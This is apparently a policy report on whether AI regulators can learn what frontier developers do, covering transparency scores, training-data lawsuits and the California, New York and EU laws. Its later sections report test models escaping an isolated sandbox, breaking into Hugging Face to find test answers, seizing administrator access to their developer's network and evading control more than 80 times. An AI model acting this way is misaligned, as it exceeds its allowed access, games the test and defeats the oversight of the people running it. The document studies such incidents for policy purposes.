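Regulators can also encourage violators to come forward, as Kaplow and Shavell proposed in theory. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties under its Audit Policy and given a loose assurance that it will not seek criminal charges. To qualify, a company must find the violation through its own checks, report it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

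Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) asked whether such facilities went on to pollute less and whether the EPA inspected them less often. They studied facilities across the country that were subject to the Clean Air Act, using inspection records from 1991 to 2003. They measured performance by accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and leaks from ruptured tanks. A count of violations would have been misleading because inspectors find fewer violations at plants they visit less often.

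On average, facilities that reported themselves had fewer accidental releases and inspections afterward. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of both effects only among facilities with clean records. Facilities with a history of violations showed no improvement, and regulators did not significantly reduce their inspections. Summarizing the work, Short (2008) wrote that self-reporting distinguished "great" companies from "merely good" ones but could not identify bad companies that had reformed.

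The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), reached a more favourable conclusion. According to its abstract, companies that disclosed violations improved their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators were justified in shifting inspections away from them. The abstract does not limit these results to companies with clean records.

These findings do not prove that self-reporting caused the improvement. Companies chose whether to disclose, and managers who were already tightening their procedures may have been more willing to do so. Facilities also supply the data on toxic releases themselves, as the law requires, so a company that hid spills would have looked cleaner than it was.

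Toffel and Short argue that a regulator can learn more from a confession than from most voluntary programmes, because a company that confesses has to pay for internal audits and admit that it broke the law. Programmes that require neither are easy to join, and most of the studies that Toffel and Short reviewed found little connection between such programmes and better performance. EPA staff disagreed about what a confession meant. One inspector said it would make her less suspicious, while another thought that a plant with one mistake probably had others.

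*Big field, small potatoes* (2004) compared the violations that companies reported themselves with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions.

A similar policy for AI could lead developers to report late filings or miscounted training compute, provided they expected officials to find these problems anyway. It would probably do less to reveal a secret training run. If it copied the EPA's exclusions, it would offer nothing to a developer whose violation had caused serious harm. AI rules are also so new that regulators have no long compliance records to help them decide whose reports to trust.

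The EPA had another reason to welcome confessions, which freed inspectors to visit thousands of other plants. About half of US states said they lacked the resources to carry out the inspections they had promised. A regulator of ten frontier developers would free little inspection time by visiting one of them less often, and would lose much of its independent evidence about that company.

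## How much AI developers disclose, measured over time

AI developers lack the long compliance records of the plants that the EPA inspects, but since 2023 university researchers have scored how much these companies disclose to the public. If legal risk leads developers to disclose less, the scores should fall, most of all on subjects that could get a company into legal trouble.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

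*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and risks, and the remaining 36 concern how people use it.

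The researchers invited companies to write their own reports, and seven did. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average, so a score partly depends on how much effort a company put into answering.

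The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. About two-thirds of the latest fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index and averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, about six points less than in 2024.

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
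| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fall of less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |

Even these changes don't measure disclosure consistently, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. For instance, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, but now has to list the ones it deliberately trained for. Mistral and Anthropic also wrote their own reports in 2024 but left this to the researchers in 2025, when companies that did so scored about half as much as the rest.

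Some companies began disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and its training compute, 6 × 10^23 operations, but in 2025 it disclosed neither. The 2024 compute figure was about a seventeenth of the EU threshold, so AI21 probably did not withhold the newer figure to avoid a legal limit. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published long ones for earlier versions.

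A lower score does not always leave a regulator worse off. In 2024 Meta reported to the index that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it gave only the type of chip and the total time, 7.38 million hours on H100s, which Wan and colleagues count as a regression. But the European Commission's second method of estimating compute starts from chip-hours. At half the chips' peak speed, Meta's figure implies about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The total covers more than one model, so it does not show that any single model crossed the EU threshold.

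Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used for their final training runs. The legal thresholds are meant to cover the models thought to have used the most compute, but Wan and colleagues note that the developers of these models disclose the least about how much they used.

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history and shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks and want assurances about it. It also has less to protect than a frontier developer. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run.

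Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The December 2025 edition is still the newest listed on the project's website. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organizations, reports that developers increasingly share information in private. Governments may therefore still receive some of the information that developers no longer publish.

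### Training data and lawsuits

Training data is the closest thing to a test of whether legal risk makes developers disclose less, because a developer that names a source may help the source's owner sue. In 2020 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, listed five datasets and the number of tokens in each. Two were collections of books, which OpenAI identified only as Books1 and Books2. In February 2023 Meta's first Llama paper listed seven sources and the share of training text from each. One was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate library.

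Book authors soon used both papers in court. Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI on 28 June 2023. In their complaint, they used the sizes in the GPT-3 paper to estimate that Books2 held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered so many. On 7 July another group of authors sued Meta. They didn't need such an estimate because Meta's paper had named Books3.

Meta disclosed less about its training data in later Llama papers than in the first. When it released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, it described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 was exact about training compute but gave only rough proportions of general knowledge, code and other material in the training data, with no list of sources comparable to the first paper's.

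OpenAI had begun withholding information earlier and on more subjects. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more than safety in that decision at that point.

OpenAI withheld its data three months before Tremblay and Awad sued. Llama 2 came out only 11 days after the suit against Meta, when most of its paper was presumably finished. These dates rule out the simple explanation that developers stopped disclosing because authors had sued them. But both companies could foresee the risk of lawsuits. Programmers had sued OpenAI over the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in November 2022, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images had sued makers of image generators early in 2023.

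The details each company kept publishing are better evidence of its motives than the dates. Meta kept publishing its compute and token counts, which rivals could use, but left out its data sources, which plaintiffs could use, and this fits fear of lawsuits. OpenAI withheld all of these details at once, which fits concern about competition at least as well as fear of lawsuits.

There is also some direct evidence of motive at Meta. In February 2025, TechCrunch reported on internal messages that came out in the authors' lawsuit. In one, a manager discussed training on LibGen, another pirate library, and listed ways to reduce the legal risk, including not disclosing that Meta had used it. The message concerns one dataset at one company, and outsiders saw it only because of the lawsuit. Courts can also give outsiders access to the data itself. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen,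 Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a ruling in the OpenAI case that let authors inspect training data.

Companies seldom cite lawsuits as their reason for withholding information, and would have little to gain by doing so. Anthropic's entry in the 2025 index describes the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google was more specific, saying that attackers who knew a model's training sources could plant harmful text in them (data poisoning), and that rivals who knew the compute and number of parameters could work out parts of its approach. Wan and colleagues think that copyright suits discourage disclosure about data, and that heavy investment leads companies to treat computing as a competitive secret.

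The index scores offer a rough way to compare these explanations. Fear of copyright suits gives a developer reason to hide where its data came from, but not how many computing operations it used. Litigation therefore cannot explain why companies earned only 26% of the available points on computing, less than the 31% they earned on how they acquired data. It also does not easily explain why only IBM named its licensed data sources, since a developer that has paid for data has little to fear from the owner. Competition explains both results, although some licences may also require secrecy.

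Security concerns explain less of this secrecy. Nobody can poison a book that is already in print, so the risk of data poisoning is a poor reason to hide a list of training books. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, were also willing to describe how they protect their models from theft.

Nondisclosure is harder to interpret when developers let anyone download their models, because competitors already have the finished model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of this kind and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. The developers may have withheld it because of lawsuits, or because a rival could use it to build the next model.

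Litigation is a convincing explanation for why developers don't name particular sources they used without permission. Competition better explains the broader lack of disclosure about compute and model design. This matters for AI rules because their thresholds depend on compute, and developers were already withholding compute figures before any law gave them a reason to.

### When disclosure became compulsory

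California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. Shen and colleagues report that legislators made the bill vaguer after industry groups objected, replacing "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowing developers to give ranges instead of exact numbers of data points.

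The first disclosures under the law gave little detail. OpenAI posted a short document describing its data as a mixture of public, partner, user and synthetic material. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. Anthropic's disclosure was the most detailed and tried to cover every item in the law. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forced the company to speak and to hand its trade secrets to competitors.

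Google acknowledged that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material and personal information, but an author cannot tell from this whether Google used a particular book. Shen and colleagues describe a similar response to a US rule on food labels. Once companies had to declare sesame, some listed it on more products, because they were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little.

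Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between the aims of such laws and their results. First, the law may require the wrong information. To find out whether a developer used their work, authors would need to be able to submit it and get a yes or no, and no current policy requires that. Second, there may be no one who enforces the law or can check developers' answers. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, and outsiders cannot confirm most of the required statements by testing a model. Third, accurate information may change nothing, for example if every good model was trained on the same disputed material and customers have no alternative.

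The second gap also gives developers a financial reason to stay vague. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors. If full disclosure raised a company's chance of paying a settlement that size by more than one in 600,000, the company would lose less on average by accepting a single $2,500 penalty. A court could count many violations, but 1,000 of them would cost at most $2.5 million.

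The EU allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million. If that fine were certain, withholding a disclosure would save the company money only if disclosing raised the chance of a $1.5 billion settlement by more than 20 percentage points. If the chance of a fine were one in ten, the threshold would be two points.

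Developers' behaviour in Europe suggests that they respond more to enforcement than to the duty to publish a summary of their training data. The duty applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it for another year. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Both published very brief descriptions of their data, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found far less detailed than the official template requires. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and could find none from OpenAI, Google or xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*).

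By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 public summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and judged that another 20 models still lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries and 46 models without one. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol. A missing summary is not always a violation, because one document can cover several closely related models.

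The threat of fines led developers to publish summaries, but the summaries contain little detail. The lab gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Under the template, developers are supposed to name the websites they crawled, but in August the lab found that none had. It also found that the summaries mentioned none of the data sources then in dispute in lawsuits. That omission is only weak evidence that developers feared litigation, because they hadn't named any crawled websites at all.

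Smaller developers did much better. Apertus, a model from a Swiss public consortium, earned an A and an A+. The consortium had less commercial advantage to protect and may have chosen its data knowing it would publish the details. The grades therefore show that publishing a detailed summary is practical, but not that a company with disputed data could do so without risk.

The AI Office may now push for more disclosure. The lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating whether the training data summaries comply. But officials do not plan to compare them with the data. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission will not audit the content, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. Food labels suggest that disclosures can be inaccurate when officials do not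 check them. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling.

### The lag between internal and public models

Developers may publish information about a model months after building it. Few give the dates outsiders would need to measure the delay. In the 2025 index, seven developers described the stages of a release. Google described internal testing, followed by access for trusted outsiders and then for a small share of users, but did not say how long each stage lasts.

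The best-documented delay between training a model and announcing it is GPT-4's. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, about seven months later. Both dates come from OpenAI, which had a reason to disclose when training ended because it wanted credit for spending the time on safety work. One model from 2023 is weak evidence of how long the delay is today.

Another method uses the date of the newest training data to estimate the longest time a developer could have kept a finished model internal. The developer cannot finish the model before collecting that data, so the delay can be no longer than the time between the newest data and the release. Meta's data for Llama 3 ran to the end of 2023, and it released the 405-billion-parameter version in July 2024, so the delay was under seven months. It was probably much shorter, because training takes months. The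 method fails if a company keeps adding new data to an old model, because an earlier version may already have been in use.

Leaks can reveal a capability before its developer announces it. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff were excited about an internal project called Q*, which could solve simple mathematical problems. Reuters later linked Q* to a reasoning project named Strawberry. OpenAI released o1, the first model to come from Strawberry, in September 2024, ten months after the leak. The leaked system was an early experiment, so those ten months reflect how long the research took as well as how long OpenAI kept quiet.

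Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months fits these cases, but it rests on his judgement as a former insider, and he expects the gap to grow. His figure is easy to confuse with Mozilla's estimate that the best freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Mozilla's estimate compares only public models, so it doesn't measure how far ahead companies' in-house models are.

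A company can also announce a capability long before it releases the model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with a mathematical proof by an unreleased model. The delay before the announcement may then be only days or weeks, while customers and independent testers wait much longer for access to the model. A regulator can ask questions once the capability is announced, but nobody outside the company can yet test the model to check the answers.

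### What developers still volunteer

Developers still publish information about their models despite the fall in the index. Anthropic, for example, released an analysis of a million conversations with its model Claude. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published tests of risks at the time of release. This difference is what one would expect, because good test results help to sell a model, while Wan and colleagues suggest that risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

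In November 2026, OpenAI reported in the post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Four days later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it published the record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how well its base models predict unseen text. METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

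A company worried only about competitors would have kept that record private. OpenAI also volunteered both posts two months after Sanders and Casar proposed banning systems that can automate AI research, so it was advertising progress towards something Congress might outlaw. This is evidence against the view that the mere prospect of a rule makes developers secretive. It is weaker evidence about how they would behave under a rule in force, because Congress had not passed the bill and OpenAI risked no penalty by posting. The posts also reported progress, as publicity usually does, and a loss curve and a task score do not show whether a training run crossed a compute threshold.

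## What AI laws let regulators see, and the first test cases

By the time OpenAI published those posts, several AI laws narrower than the proposed ban had passed. Developers were deciding what to disclose, and officials could fine them. To enforce such a law, an official has to find out first that it applies to a developer and then that the developer has broken it.

### California's published promises

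SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the 10^26 threshold, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* adds that the framework must cover internal governance, incident response and the security of unreleased models. Before releasing a new model, the companies must also publish a transparency report summarizing the model's capabilities and the results of its risk assessments.

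An official can compare the two documents and look for a safeguard that the company promised and then skipped. But the company decides what to promise, and it can make violations less likely by making its promises vague.

The state receives other information privately. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to comply, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

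SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state that the law applies to it. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue has published no framework. It is breaking the law if its largest model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train but not if the model took 8 × 10^25, and its website looks the same either way.

A company with little revenue can escape most of the duties however much computing power it uses. A startup that spent $1 billion of its investors' money on a training run before selling anything would have to report critical incidents but would not need a framework. It would also have few customers to impress, so officials could not count on its publicity either. In the findings quoted by AGORA, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need more legislation.

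### Registration in New York and notification in Europe

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but adds a register. Kwon and Casper explain that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years.

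The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers know in advance how much computing power a large training run will use because they have to reserve it long before the run starts. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission learns of a model it wasn't notified about, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk, including in response to an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of larger models.

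Once the Commission knows of a model, it can demand documents and fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| How officials learn whom the law covers | They must work it out | Developers register | Developers notify each model, or the Commission designates it |
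| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential quarterly summaries | Confidential quarterly summaries | A general description of the developer's safety processes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
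| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. It adds a yearly audit of each large developer's safety practices by an independent third party, which Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes as mandatory. An auditor can examine more than the published documents, but only at a company that has accepted that the law applies to it.

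*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's approach lets companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It also treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort through incident reports. Kwon and Casper are less hopeful about the checking. They point out that California and New York ask for summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and that neither law gives officials a technical way to verify the summaries.

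### The circle of jurisdiction

To enforce a law, an agency normally first establishes that an activity falls under its authority, then compels the people responsible to hand over information, judges whether they complied with the law, and penalizes them if they did not. Kwon and Casper argue that the first step fails for AI models that stay inside a company. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as training compute, capabilities and use, but the agency can demand those facts only from a company it already knows to be under its authority.

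The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Few regulators could demand more, but the department would need to know which developers to ask. The bill's main penalty, a ban on deployment, would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful system internally for years in breach of the bill, and the department would probably not find out unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

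Registration partly breaks this circle because the developer has to file without being asked. It gives officials a list of companies to question, and it reduces the evidence they need against a company missing from the list. Officials can already see that the company never filed, so they only have to prove that it crossed the compute threshold. Without a register, they would also have to prove that it broke some other duty. They still need an independent source of evidence that the company crossed the threshold.

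A register adds little for the best-known developers, because everyone already knows that OpenAI and Google train very large models. It would be most useful for identifying an obscure company that had quietly acquired enough chips to train one, provided that the company was honest or afraid of getting caught.

### How internal deployment restores it

New York officials will be able to look up which developers have registered, but the register will not list the models those developers use internally. If a registered company has three unreleased models, officials will have no way of knowing how many there are or which one to ask about. Kwon and Casper therefore credit the register only with identifying developers.

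The RAISE Act also leaves a geographic gap, because it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A California company that sells its model across the country would fall under the Act. But if it kept a stronger model inside its California offices, that model might never be covered, and California has no register.

Both states require large developers to report on internal use. A developer must review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" within the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company might let 50 engineers use a new model for a month and call this testing, even if they had come to depend on it for their work.

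Quarterly summaries can also become outdated. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a developer assesses a system in January, then changes it every day in February, training it further and connecting it to more tools. By March its abilities may be very different. But the developer decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it can treat each day's change as too small to count. An internal system also need not have distinct versions, unlike a released product, whose customers object if it changes constantly.

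The EU law is less clear about models that only the developer can use. Its duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer puts a model "on the market", which seems to exclude these internal models. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act could still apply, because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and its preamble treats a model as marketed once the developer has built it into such a system. An internal coding agent with access to the company's servers would probably qualify. The preamble also exempts models used purely for internal processes, except those with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the rules. The preamble guides courts but does not bind them, so a developer could contest this reading.

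Even if the Act does apply, the Commission will know less about internal models. Developers can comply with the Act by following a code of practice, under which they send a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they market it. For a model used internally, the main document is a general description of how the company manages risk. Developers must still report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, so officials could hear about an accident involving a model they didn't know existed.

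### Proposals in Congress

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, although OpenAI and Anthropic support one pending bill. In December 2026 the publication Transformer compared three leading proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

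The three proposals differ in what the regulator would see before a model's release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Companies would therefore have to come forward before selling a model, but the requirement would not by itself cover models they never release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about unreleased models directly, but only at companies the government had already identified. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have fewer violations to look for.

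### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework required safeguards against models in that category deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

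The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, the company had broken a promise that SB 53 made binding. Nolan (2026) reports both the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had set out this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and used proxies instead.

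The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure the new one fell short. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous promise before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Outsiders could make the allegation because OpenAI had put so much in writing. The framework contained the promise, Altman gave the risk rating, and the safety report indicated which safeguards the company thought it needed. No information came from insiders or inspectors. In this respect the law worked as intended, since anyone with an internet connection could check a developer's conduct against its promises.

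They could not settle the dispute, though. It was partly about the meaning of a sentence, which a court could decide from the documents, and partly about whether the model could work independently for long periods. The best evidence on the second question was in OpenAI's internal tests, and only an investigator with legal powers could have obtained the full results.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No public finding or fine under SB 53 seems to have followed, so other developers could not learn from the case how precisely a company must follow its own framework.

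The allegation depended on OpenAI's decision to rate its model "high". If the company had rated it one level lower or written a looser framework, the Midas Project would have had no basis for its allegation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said that SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and change it when necessary. A developer that wants to avoid a similar allegation can lawfully rewrite its framework in vaguer terms, as long as it publishes the change within 30 days.

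### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models, including one it had not released, could hack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so and confined them to an isolated part of its network. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test.

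KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reconstructs how the public learned of this. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down without help. On 16 July it announced the breach, which it said matched the attacks by autonomous AI agents that the industry had predicted. Some days later, OpenAI worked out that its own tests were responsible and then disclosed its role. That same week it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from isolation and posted to the software site GitHub.

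The victim was therefore the source of information independent of OpenAI. OpenAI could have noticed first, because the models were running on its own computers. California's attorney general later alleged that over several weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of it. Most of the incidents that the law counts as critical involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage. The law also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception points to a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The state concluded that the intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026)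 in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

A shorter deadline like New York's would have made no difference to an incident that fell outside the definition. The European code might have covered it, since developers that follow the code must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. But they report to officials, so the public still might not have heard about it.

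SB 53 also starts the reporting period on the day a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents than a careful rival, and so will have fewer to report. Similarly, a developer can avoid a dangerous result by never running the test, though poor monitoring may be accidental.

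### Disclosures by other companies and a proposed amendment

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic had already described an episode in which a researcher challenged a version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and the model went further than asked. When KQED published its account in July, Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had reported nothing comparable. They may have had no such incidents, failed to detect them, or decided not to disclose them.

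The disclosures came close together, which suggests that companies find it easier to admit a problem once a competitor has done so. If Anthropic or Meta had come forward before OpenAI's announcement, it would have been the only company admitting a problem. An admission is less embarrassing when several firms make it, and it can even reassure customers that a company is looking for problems.

On 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such hacks. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. A monitoring duty would partly remove the advantage developers gain by not looking for incidents. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it, and The Next Web reports that it was the first major AI developer to ask for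 changes.

Its narrow proposal defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but not an agent taking over its developer's own systems. The state says OpenAI's agents did that too, gaining administrator access to critical parts of the company's network. The definition also seems to exclude the model that posted to GitHub, if posting there was all it did.

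The request reached Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. In November, *Trust but Verify* still listed making sure the government is told enough about serious incidents as a future task for California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September, he was arguing that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed the stricter bill in 2024.

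From January 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual, anonymized account of the critical safety incidents it has heard about, according to Fisher Phillips. The first account could omit the best-known AI accident of 2026 and still be accurate.

### The attorney general's investigation

State officials used older laws instead. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird ordered OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena in early October. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI was disclosing further incidents at the time and the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping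 up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled customers and the public about its safeguards.

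Neither law depends on a compute threshold, so the state did not have to show how much compute OpenAI had used to train any model. General laws like these avoid the circle of jurisdiction because they apply to every business in California. But they usually help only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Bonta, like the public, learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face and OpenAI.

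During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. As of July, OpenAI had told the public about two cases. The comparison is rough, because some of the 80 may have happened later and many may have been trivial, but it suggests how much a company's announcements can leave out when nobody outside the company has noticed an incident.

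The investigation also showed the limits of a subpoena. The state complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, much of what officials received was already public, although they had demanded more. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information.

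### Whether disclosure paid

OpenAI told the public about its role although no law required it to, and the state sued four months later. Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. A rival considering whether to announce its own incident could easily decide to keep quiet.

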